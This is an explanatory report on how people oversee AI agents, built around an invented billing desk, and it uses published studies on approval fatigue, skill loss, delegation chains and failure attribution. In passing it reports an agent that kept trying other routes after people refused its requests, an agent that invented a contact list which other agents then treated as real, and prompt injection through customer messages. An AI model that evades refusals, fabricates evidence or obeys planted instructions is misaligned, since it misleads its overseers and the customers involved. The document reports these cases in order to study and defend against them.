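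Sampling works less well for the replaced meters. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily disputes involve one. A random sample of 60 will miss all ten on about 54% of days, but the chance of missing them for a whole week is only about 4%, so the handler will almost certainly see one by Friday. But she still has to recognize the error even though every reading matches every charge. A reviewer without her experience would mark the case correct, and the company would be reassured by an error rate that is too low. Sampling therefore saves reviewers time but depends even more on their skill. It also doesn't help customers whose cases aren't in the sample.

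### What people approve when agents ask

Much of the measured evidence on human approval comes from programming. Coding agents often ask permission to run commands, which can range from listing files to deleting a database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

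Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This doesn't by itself show that they review carelessly, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, so they are willing to disagree with it when they have something substantial to read.

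Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an ordinary approval request, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated classifier, a separate program that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

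Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a practice environment, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. The figures for early and late requests come from different testers, who may have differed in other ways. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily. It shows that software can do better than a tired person at spotting plainly dangerous commands. The doubled bill is harder to spot, because nothing in the file looks dangerous.

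People who are careful in one part of their work aren't necessarily careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents did this more often, so awareness alone doesn't seem to help. The sample was not representative, and the survey relied on self-reports, which can be wrong. For example, *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up.

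Agents' requests for approval can be too frequent or too unclear for people to review properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever instructions the file contains.

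Frequent approval can also reflect earned trust. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which could be a better use of their attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. One person it quotes had refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other ways, so refusing may not feel worth the effort.

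As the reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues approved more of the agents' changes, their written comments on the code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The researchers take this as a sign of declining scrutiny, and the reviewers may have been tired. But they may also have been right to approve more, since developers updated the agents during the study and better code needs fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of code quality to check this. They did show that the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approval of changes written by people fell over the same months.

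Even reviewers who aren't tired can approve mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. Experience protected them somewhat, so it is worrying that reviewers may lose it.

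### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how operators in industrial control rooms lose their skill. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator watches a process that usually runs well and takes over when it doesn't, so they get less practice as the automation improves. People learn to control a process by controlling it, and an operator who only watches slowly loses the ability. When an alarm does go off, an operator who is out of practice has to handle an unusually difficult situation.

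Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents. A person who supervises an agent has to follow a long series of plans, actions and explanations that come faster than she can read them. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as treating a well-written plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives. Supervising the agent therefore weakens her judgment, and she depends more on the shortcuts.

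Mitchell and colleagues describe a further potential problem, a feedback loop that Bainbridge's control rooms didn't have. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat approval as success, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim. Future agents would then produce work that is even harder to review critically. The paper argues from other people's studies and doesn't measure this loop.

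More reliable agents could also make the remaining errors harder to see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A handler who sees one wrong refusal in a hundred may well get used to finding nothing, although reading a billing file isn't a visual search.

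Several recent works predict that skills will erode in workplaces with agents. The largest numbers come from *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), which reports 8,356 risk scenarios. Of these, 21.3% concern workers losing skills or the ability to oversee the agent, and in 97% of that group the agent assists a worker instead of replacing one. But a language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the scenarios from a US government list of job tasks. Its instructions included a framework that listed over-reliance on agents as a risk, so it's not surprising that the model wrote about it often. A group of 45 workers rated a sample as plausible, averaging about 4 out of 5. The researchers warn that the shares do not estimate how often these things happen. The study is useful as a list of what to look for, especially where a worker stays involved and the arrangement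 therefore seems safe.

Lost skill may also be hard to recover. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that when an organization withdraws an AI system, the human ability it displaced does not come back by itself. Rohde makes a similar argument about beginners, who learn a profession through simple tasks that companies now give to software. Both arguments are conceptual and rest on older research. If they are right, a company that switched off the billing desk's decision agent after a scandal would still have 1,000 disputes a day but few people who know how to handle them.

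### Measured losses of skill

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It compares examinations the doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

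A drop of six percentage points among experienced doctors within months is alarming if the software caused it, but the study can't establish that. It was observational, with no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and the patients or workload may have changed at the same time. It also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had become less attentive when the highlighting was off. They might correct inattention more quickly than a loss of skill.

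Randomized trials avoid some of these problems, though they have mostly studied learning and not the loss of existing expertise. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library new to them. Half of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz about the library afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the rest. The assistant group had finished the tasks only slightly faster, and the difference could have been chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is close to what a reviewer does.

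Participants who handed the whole task to the assistant scored poorly, while those who asked it for explanations or put conceptual questions to it did about as well as people without it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better scores may reflect who they were. The trial shows that people can finish a task without learning from it. It covered only a single session with a chat assistant, so it doesn't show what happens to experts who supervise agents for years.

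In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial to test whether the design of the tool could prevent the harm. They gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody had help. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers did 127% better in practice. On the exam they did about as well as students who had never used a chatbot, so this design removed the harm but didn't leave them with more skill.

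Together, these studies make skill loss a reasonable worry for a company that uses agents. But none of them measured it among office workers who review agents' decisions, so they don't show how quickly the handlers at a billing desk would lose their skill.

### Keeping reviewers able to judge

Mitchell and colleagues collect many remedies from earlier research and add a few of their own, without testing them. Some have evidence from other settings, such as having a reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the agent's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways of slowing people down. One made people wait for the AI's suggestion, and the other showed it only if they asked. Their 199 participants had to choose a substitute ingredient that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Participants were less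 likely to follow wrong suggestions with these designs than with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation, but they liked them less. The benefit went mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard.

Committing to an answer first may make reviewers more independent but also more attached to their own answers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the system afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. At the billing desk, a handler who decides before seeing the refusal is more likely to look up the meter dates, but she'll also sometimes defend a mistake that the agent had avoided.

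The desk doesn't have time for such friction on all 1,000 disputes, so it has to choose where to add it. Anthropic's figures on plans and commands suggest that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. This is weak evidence, because people may reject a plan over a matter of taste but a command only when it looks harmful. For a handler, one screen with the disputed bill, its history and the proposed answer is probably more useful than four separate requests, each to approve one agent's step.

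Planted errors can show whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Airport scanners similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The company could add a few refusals it knows to be wrong to each handler's queue, and give handlers who miss them a break or more training. Planting them would also make errors less rare. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers can turn against staff. Handlers may also learn to recognize the planted cases without getting better at finding real ones.

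Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, as do Yu and colleagues, but neither group tested it. Rotation could mean moving people between reviewing agents' work and doing their own, or limiting how many of an agent's decisions one person reviews. Moving people between types of case would be riskier. If the company had moved its experienced handler every month, she might never have noticed the problem with replaced meters.

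Regular practice without the agent is the most direct remedy for lost practice, and the desk can calculate how much review capacity it takes up. Suppose each handler resolves nine disputes a week from scratch, at 20 minutes each. That takes three of her 30 hours, so the desk's capacity falls from 180 reviews a day to 162. It is unclear how much practice is enough. The doctors in Poland kept doing some examinations without the software, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If the software caused the fall, that unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

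### Skills that may safely lapse

People may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and rules based on today's difficulties would then soon be out of date. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this objection and reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to read, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. The distinction is fair, but people might still adapt, and the studies so far are too short to show whether they do.

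A stronger version of the objection is that people have always let some skills lapse. Few accountants can add long columns in their heads as quickly as their predecessors could, and their accounts are no worse for it. Maintaining every old skill would take hours that people could spend on cases that need their attention.

Skills also fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the plane by hand, even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position or noticing that an instrument had failed. The study was small, but it suggests that employers should worry more about the loss of judgment than the loss of routine technique.

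Whether a skill can safely lapse also depends on what people can use instead if the automation fails. An accountant whose spreadsheet fails can use another one, but a ship that loses satellite positioning has few alternatives. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars when satellites seemed to have replaced it, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt the satellites.

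By this standard, the handlers at the billing desk could safely forget how to divide a monthly charge over 17 days, because software does it reliably and anyone with a calculator can check the result. But they would need to keep their ability to notice an odd bill, because the company has no other check on bills for replaced meters. If that ability faded, the error rate recorded in the weekly sample would fall, and only customers' complaints would suggest that anything was wrong.

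## Roles and permissions that can be inspected

A handler with the time and skill to judge a refusal still needs to know what the decision agent was supposed to do. A role record puts this information in one readable document. When a customer asks why the company refused her refund, an employee should be able to look up the agent's task, what it could read and change, how much it could spend, and when its permissions were due to expire. The record should also include who gave the agent this authority, who owns the workflow, when the agent had to hand a case to a person, and which version was running that day.

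The record is one part of what Liu calls an interface organization, the arrangement that connects a group of agents to the people who answer for its work. The arrangement determines which of the agents' results may enter people's work, what evidence and doubts must come with them, what the agents may do, which traces the company keeps, and where a person must still decide. Liu's experiments compared ways of organizing agents and did not test how the proposed arrangement works for the people around them.

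### A role record for the decision agent

At the invented billing desk, the decision agent's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | "Billing decision", with a separate number for each running copy |
| Task | Grant or refuse corrections to household electricity bills under the written refund policy |
| May read | Readings, charges, payments and messages for the disputed account, going back 24 months |
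| May change | The status of the dispute; the account balance, by a credit through the payment agent |
| May not | Change readings or prices, cut off a supply, write to customers, or open accounts that are not in dispute |
| Spending limit | $200 per dispute, and $15,000 per day for all copies together |
| Time limit | Authority over a dispute ends when the dispute closes, or after 24 hours; the whole role lapses on December 31, 2026 unless renewed |
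| Authority granted by | The head of customer accounts, on September 1, 2026; the orchestrator passes it on case by case |
| Accountable owner | The desk manager, who can suspend the agent herself |
| Must hand over to a handler | Credits above $200; missing or conflicting records; a meter replaced during the billing period |
| May pass work to | The payment agent, only to book credits |
| Version | Model version, instructions no. 14, refund policy of August 2026 |

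The desk manager now knows that she can stop the agent without asking the IT department. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the power to withdraw an agent's authority, which belongs to the party it acts for, from the power to shut it down, which belongs to the party that runs it. If an outside vendor ran the decision agent, the utility company could cut off the agent's access to the billing system at once, but only the vendor could switch off the software. A role record should therefore show who has each power.

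The version matters because the same agent may behave differently after an update. If a customer objects in December to a refusal from September, the reviewer needs the instructions and policy that applied in September. The reviewer also needs to know what authority people had at the time. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for assessing companies' agents, uses the word "standing" for the authority that a person or agent holds at a particular time. If an employee who approved an exception in September has since changed jobs, the record should still show that she was entitled to approve it.

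The record includes the entry about replaced meters only because someone asked the experienced handler. Without that entry, the record would look just as complete, but the agent would still refuse to correct the doubled bill.

A written role doesn't restrain an agent. Software can enforce some entries, such as the $200 limit, but others depend on how the model interprets its instructions. The agent might treat a small bakery as a household, or misread an exception in the refund policy. Its explanation may not reveal the mistake, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it then does. The company can compare a sample of traces with the record. Where possible, it should generate the record from the software settings, because otherwise someone may raise the limit in the payment system and forget to update the record.

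### How authority travels from a person to the last agent

A role record describes one agent, so to check whether a particular credit was authorized, the company has to follow the whole delegation chain. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, lists ways such chains fail and possible controls for each. It draws on published research and conversations with companies, and it presents the controls as options whose costs each deployer must weigh.

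The chain starts with identity. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity and linking it to a named owner. If 40 copies of the decision agent share one login, the billing system can't show which copy booked a credit. If the agent borrows a handler's login, the system will show that the handler booked the credit.

A grant with a defined scope comes next. The head of customer accounts lets the orchestrator open disputed accounts and approve credits of up to $200 per dispute. When a customer complains about a doubled bill, the orchestrator makes an onward grant to the decision agent. This grant should be narrower and cover only her account, because the decision agent doesn't need to open anyone else's. If the decision agent approves a credit, it makes a still narrower grant to the payment agent, which may only book that amount on that account.

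Each grant of authority also needs an end. A time limit is useful because nobody has to remember to withdraw the grant, but some grants have to end early. Suppose the desk manager discovers at noon that the decision agent is misreading a new policy, and she revokes its authority. If the software checks permissions only when a case begins, the agent will still finish the cases it started that morning, even though it no longer has the authority to do so. Reid and colleagues recommend checking again before every important action and interrupting work when a permission changes.

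Stopping one agent may also leave others running. An orchestrator can start extra agents on a busy day, and these may keep running after someone shuts the orchestrator down. Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down an agent should also shut down all the agents below it in the chain, with automatic time limits and a cap on the number of agents as a backstop.

All this assumes one company controls every agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. But a customer may use her own AI agent to write to the billing desk. The company can still limit what its own agents do in response, but it can't look up who authorized the customer's agent or revoke that authority.

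### No agent can pass on more than it holds

The basic rule for a delegation chain is containment. Write A₀ for the authority of the person who starts the chain, and A₁, A₂ and so on for what each agent in turn may do on this task. Then each set must lie inside the one before it:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃

For a limit on a single payment, the smallest limit anywhere in the chain applies to everyone after it.

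Suppose the head of customer accounts may approve credits of up to $1,000 and grants the orchestrator $200. The orchestrator passes the same limit to the decision agent. The payment agent belongs to the finance department, which lets it book up to $500 for the department's own work. The decision agent now makes a mistake and asks for a credit of $350. The correct limit for this request is

min(1,000, 200, 200, 500) = 200

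so the payment system should refuse it. If the system checks only the payment agent's own limit, $350 is less than $500 and the credit goes through. The billing desk's limit of $200 has become $500 two agents after the orchestrator, although nobody decided to raise it.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own wider permissions for a requester who lacks them. The problem is much older than language models, but Reid and colleagues consider agents especially prone to it because models tend to treat the requests they receive as legitimate. The payment system therefore needs to check the whole chain behind a request, not only the last agent's name. The same check is needed when an agent promises a credit, because the customer may rely on the promise before any money moves.

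Containment has to cover the creation of agents too. Otherwise an agent with a $200 limit could start a new agent with a $500 limit and ask it to pay.

Total spending can exceed the limit even when every grant obeys the rule. The orchestrator could pass its $200 limit to two agents that each credit the customer $200, or one agent could book $175 twice. Each payment is within the limit, but the customer receives more than $200, much as agents overran the shared cap in Ma and colleagues' simulation. Spending authority therefore needs a running balance. If all the agents working on one dispute draw on the same $200, the payment system can refuse the first request that exceeds what is left.

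None of this would help the customer with the doubled bill, since refusing a refund costs nothing and stays within every spending limit.

### Three designs for keeping track of authority

One approach gives an agent a credential, a signed digital document that it presents like a power of attorney. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials that combine a fingerprint of the model, a profile of its usual behavior, a cryptographic key and a time-limited delegation from a person. The fingerprint and profile are meant to catch someone who gains trust with one model and then secretly replaces it with another.

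Ramil and colleagues designed this for open systems with no central authority, such as online markets where trading programs deal with strangers. A utility company can keep its own register of agents, so it needs a simpler system. If it rents its model from a developer, it would also have trouble with the fingerprint, because it can't inspect the model's files and has to rely on the developer's version name. Ramil and colleagues support their design with three theorems about detecting tampering, resisting impersonation and enforcing time limits. The theorems depend on stated assumptions, such as that nobody can break the cryptography. They don't list a trial in a working organization among their contributions.

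Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object to relying on credentials that stay fixed after they are issued. Agents choose their next step as they go, so it is hard to list every permitted action in advance, and conditions can change after permission is granted. Ibrahim and Li instead treat a delegation as a contract whose terms the software checks each time an agent acts. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while it is connected from inside the company network.

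Their system stores permissions as relations, such as "this employee owns this document" or "this employee delegated this task to this agent". In simplified form, an action goes ahead only if three conditions hold at that moment:

Allowed = existing company rule permits it **and** valid delegation reaches the agent **and** resource is within scope

The company keeps its existing access rules and adds the other two conditions. The checks run outside the model, so if hidden instructions in a customer's message trick the decision agent into requesting $5,000, the payment system will still refuse. Ibrahim and Li offer formal proofs and measure the delay the extra checks add on large artificial sets of permissions. This is evidence about the software, but it doesn't show that a company's staff would write the right rules.

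Access rules also can't make an agent do something it ought to do; they can only block actions. The decision agent has a duty to hand over disputes involving replaced meters, but an access check won't detect a failure to do so if the agent refuses the refund instead. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, address this with an older international standard for describing how organizations use software. In their model, a role is a position that either a person or an agent can fill, and whoever fills it holds tokens for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. When an agent passes an obligation to a handler, the token moves to her, so the company can see that the duty is now hers and whether she has fulfilled it.

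Milosevic and Rabhi apply the model to a system that matches patients with clinical trials, and use the model to check properties such as the limits of each participant's authority. This case study is closer to real work than artificial permissions are, but one case isn't enough to tell how much effort the method would take elsewhere.

The designs could work together, because credentials establish which agent is acting, access rules determine whether it may act, and a role model tracks what it must do. Access rules seem the best place for the billing desk to start, because they would stop the $350 credit with fairly ordinary technology. The other designs need more preparation or solve problems the desk may not have.

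### Separation of duties

In many accounts departments, the clerk who enters a payment cannot also release it. This separation of duties protects the company from theft, because a dishonest clerk would need a partner. It also protects against mistakes, because a second person looks at the payment.

A company can copy the arrangement by letting the decision agent propose credits and a reviewer agent approve them. If the two have separate identities and permissions, neither can pay a customer alone. This separation is useful even when both run on the same model, because an error in one agent's permissions isn't enough to release money.

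But it may not provide a second judgment, because copies of one model tend to share errors, and hidden instructions in a customer's message may trick both. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also cite Barrak's study of a group with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small share of the early errors.

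An employee who can edit the instructions of both the decision agent and the reviewer agent controls both sides of the check. The billing desk would separate the roles better if different people maintained the two agents. The payment system could enforce the limits with fixed rules, and a handler could approve large credits. The reviewer also needs its own evidence, such as the technician's record of meter dates.

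### What a handoff must carry

When one agent passes a case to another, the next agent usually has only the information in the handoff. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, which are forms with fixed fields in place of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. In the free-text version, the chatbot's summary is accurate but omits the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive at head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. In the structured version, the fields for airport and class are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks.

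A handoff record for a billing dispute should include the customer's complaint in her own words, what the sending agent found and the source of each fact. It should separate guesses from confirmed facts and list what nobody has checked. It should also state the task, the limits on the receiving agent's authority and any deadline. For the doubled bill, the intake agent might record "customer thinks meter changed in March" as unconfirmed and leave the installation date field empty. If the software won't accept a refusal while that field is empty, another agent or a handler has to look up the date.

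The source of each fact matters because agents can mistake each other's inventions for evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A label showing who created the file and from what would have given them a reason to doubt it.

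Fixed fields preserve only what their designer thought to ask for, and an unusual complaint may not fit any of them. The customer's own words should therefore accompany the form, even if most agents never need them.

### Finding the step that went wrong

After a wrong refusal, the company will want to know which agent and which step caused it. Researchers call this failure attribution, and many of them test whether language models can do it by reading traces. An early benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that models at first named the right step in only 25.5% of the runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

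Some of the difficulty lay in the benchmark, whose traces contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, concluded that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the benchmark, a content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and the program crashed. The surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In the 25 runs that ended this way, the labelers blamed the orchestrator in 4 cases and some other agent in 21. People who have to name a responsible agent seem to name one even when the fault lies in the software around the agents.

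Chen and colleagues built a replacement, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete traces. A model that could search the trace named the right agent in 65.9% of the runs and the right step in 30.3%. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the scores fell to about 54% and 17%, which strongly supports recording what each agent received. But the model got the higher scores when it also knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, it named the right agent in 59.1% of the runs and the right step in 26.1%. This test is closer to the company's position when a complaint arrives. The tests used models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

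Later benchmarks are much larger. *CatchBench* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 runs into which researchers inserted errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only the benchmark's multi-agent runs because models already find nearly all the errors in the single-agent ones. Researchers know exactly where inserted errors are, but these errors may be easier to spot than those that arise in ordinary work.

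A high score can also be misleading. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites research by Naagarajan and Streif showing that always naming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test collections. It therefore tests whether acting on a model's diagnosis fixes the problem, rather than comparing the diagnosis with a label.

They used 62 failed runs from a simulated online retailer, where a single agent had to handle refunds, product recalls or damaged stock. A second model read the failed run, chose one step and proposed a different action. The researchers restored the simulation to the moment before that step, made the change and let the original agent continue five times. They also replayed the agent's original action five times, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try anyway. The score is the difference:

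repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation for late deliveries. Most models proposed a corrected email at step 43. With the best of these, the agent succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five after its original email, for a repair score of 80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent's success rate fell from three in five with its original action to zero, for a score of −60.

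Grok 4.7 had the highest average score of 13 recent models, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. In 5 of the 62 runs, no model could repair the failure. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when diagnosing runs it knew had failed, but 30.6 when it had to step in during a run to prevent failure, without knowing how the run would end.

This is probably the most useful test for a company, because it measures whether a diagnosis leads to a repair. But it covers only one agent at a time, in a simulation that researchers can rewind exactly. A company could replay disputes in a copy of its billing system, but it couldn't take back letters it had already sent.

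A more basic problem with attribution is that the people who label failures don't always agree on which step was decisive, and some failures have no decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore collects labels from several experts and accepts more than one answer. Chen and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest point at which it became inevitable, so if a reviewer should have caught an earlier mistake, they assign the failure to the reviewer's step. This convention is reasonable for repairing software, but someone using another convention would blame a different agent for the same events.

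Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the record is incomplete, cases where it is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, and cases where many individually reasonable actions led to harm. The doubled bill belongs mostly to the last group. An attribution tool that had to choose a step would probably choose the decision agent's refusal, although the underlying problem was that the handler lacked a rule.

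### More trace than anyone can read

The failed runs that Canale and Soulis studied averaged 66 steps. If each of the billing desk's 1,000 daily disputes left a trace of that length, the desk would produce 66,000 steps a day. Reading them at five seconds each would take about 92 hours, but the three handlers have 18 hours between them.

Long traces may also be harder to judge. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had people mark the critical error in 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for runs averaging 120, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The longer runs also involved more programming, so length may not be the only reason agreement was lower.

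Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers tools to search and summarize traces, but Ma and colleagues found that agents' summaries often leave out doubts. Reid and colleagues also recommend that a company test its arrangements by asking a reviewer to reconstruct what happened in a finished case and why. If the reviewer can't do this in an hour, the trace is not much use for accountability, however complete it is.

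Even a readable trace comes too late to stop an action. Sure describes a finance agent that prepares a $75,000 payment. A log can show afterwards that the agent sent the money without approval, but the company needed a check that held the payment until someone approved it. Sure proposes that this check produce a receipt recording the agent's identity, its authority at that moment, the policy, the evidence and the result. With such a receipt, someone reviewing a disputed refusal could skip much of the search, but would still have to decide whether the refusal was right and explain it to the customer.

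### Records of agents are also records of staff

A trace that shows when an agent handed over a case also shows which handler received it, how long she took and whether she overruled the agent. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking approvals per hour, time spent on each case and the share of decisions that reviewers overrule, so that managers can see when people have too much to review. A manager could also use these figures to rank the handlers.

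This could damage the judgment that the figures are supposed to protect. The experienced handler may spend 12 minutes on a bill that looks odd, and she will seem slow next to a colleague who approves every bill in one minute. If her pay or job depends on speed, she has a reason to stop checking meter dates. Staff may also keep useful information out of the records, as people at Google did with sensitive conversations.

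The company can't delete the names, because it needs to know who approved a refusal that a customer later disputes. A workable compromise might be to keep the handler's name with each case and let reviewers see it only when someone challenges the decision. Managers would see workload figures for the desk as a whole, so they could tell that three people can't examine 1,000 disputes, but not whom to blame for it.

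## When and how an agent should hand a decision to a person

The decision agent's role record names some cases that must go to a handler, such as credits above $200. In every other case, the agent or the software around it chooses whether to act or escalate. Escalating more often means reviewers can catch more of the agent's mistakes, but it saves people less work. How often the agent should escalate depends on how often it is right, how often the reviewer is right, how much work a review takes, and how much harm a mistake does.

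### What a review costs and what a mistake costs

Suppose a review costs c, a wrong decision costs w, and the agent's chance of being right about a particular dispute is p. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)w. If it escalates to a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the cost is c. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

c < (1 − p)w, which means p < 1 − c/w

C. K. Chow published a rule of this form in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an item. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold gives a calibrated agent a lower expected loss. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right nine times in ten when it reports 90%.

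Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability h, escalating costs c + (1 − h)w, because the company pays for the review and sometimes for a mistake as well. The agent should then escalate when

c + (1 − h)w < (1 − p)w, which means p < h − c/w

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small model that can pass its task to a larger one.

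Suppose a six-minute review at the invented billing desk costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $50, counting both the follow-up calls and the customer's loss. If reviewers were always right, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − 5/50 = 0.90, or 90%. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, that threshold falls to 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, or 85%.

Less reliable reviewers lower the threshold, because each review prevents fewer mistakes for the same $5. If rushing reduced the handlers' accuracy to 70%, the threshold would fall to 0.60. The threshold also depends on their accuracy on escalated cases, which are harder than average. In a small test by Shaikh, a small model failed 97 of 257 programming tasks. A larger model solved 81% of all the tasks but only 54 of those 97. Handlers who are right about 95% of all disputes may do much worse on the ones the agent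 escalates.

Setting w, the cost of a mistake, is partly a question of fairness. A company that counts only its own follow-up calls might set w at $20, which lowers the threshold to 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Fewer customers would then reach a person, and customers would bear the costs that the company left out. The accountable owner should therefore set w, and the role record should show it. The figure should also vary with the case. If a mistake could leave a household without electricity, w might be $500, which would raise the threshold to 0.94.

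### When the agent's confidence is too high

The rule uses the agent's true chance of being right, but the software has only an estimate. If that estimate is always five points too high, the agent will decide disputes that it should escalate, those where its true chance of being right is between 80% and 85%.

This costs little. At a true 80%, acting alone costs $10 on average and escalating costs $7.50, so the company loses at most $2.50 on any one dispute. If 100 disputes a day fall evenly within the band, the company loses an average of $1.25 on each, or $125 a day. But the loss grows with the square of the error. If the estimate were ten points too high, the company would lose an average of $2.50 on each of 200 disputes, or $500 a day.

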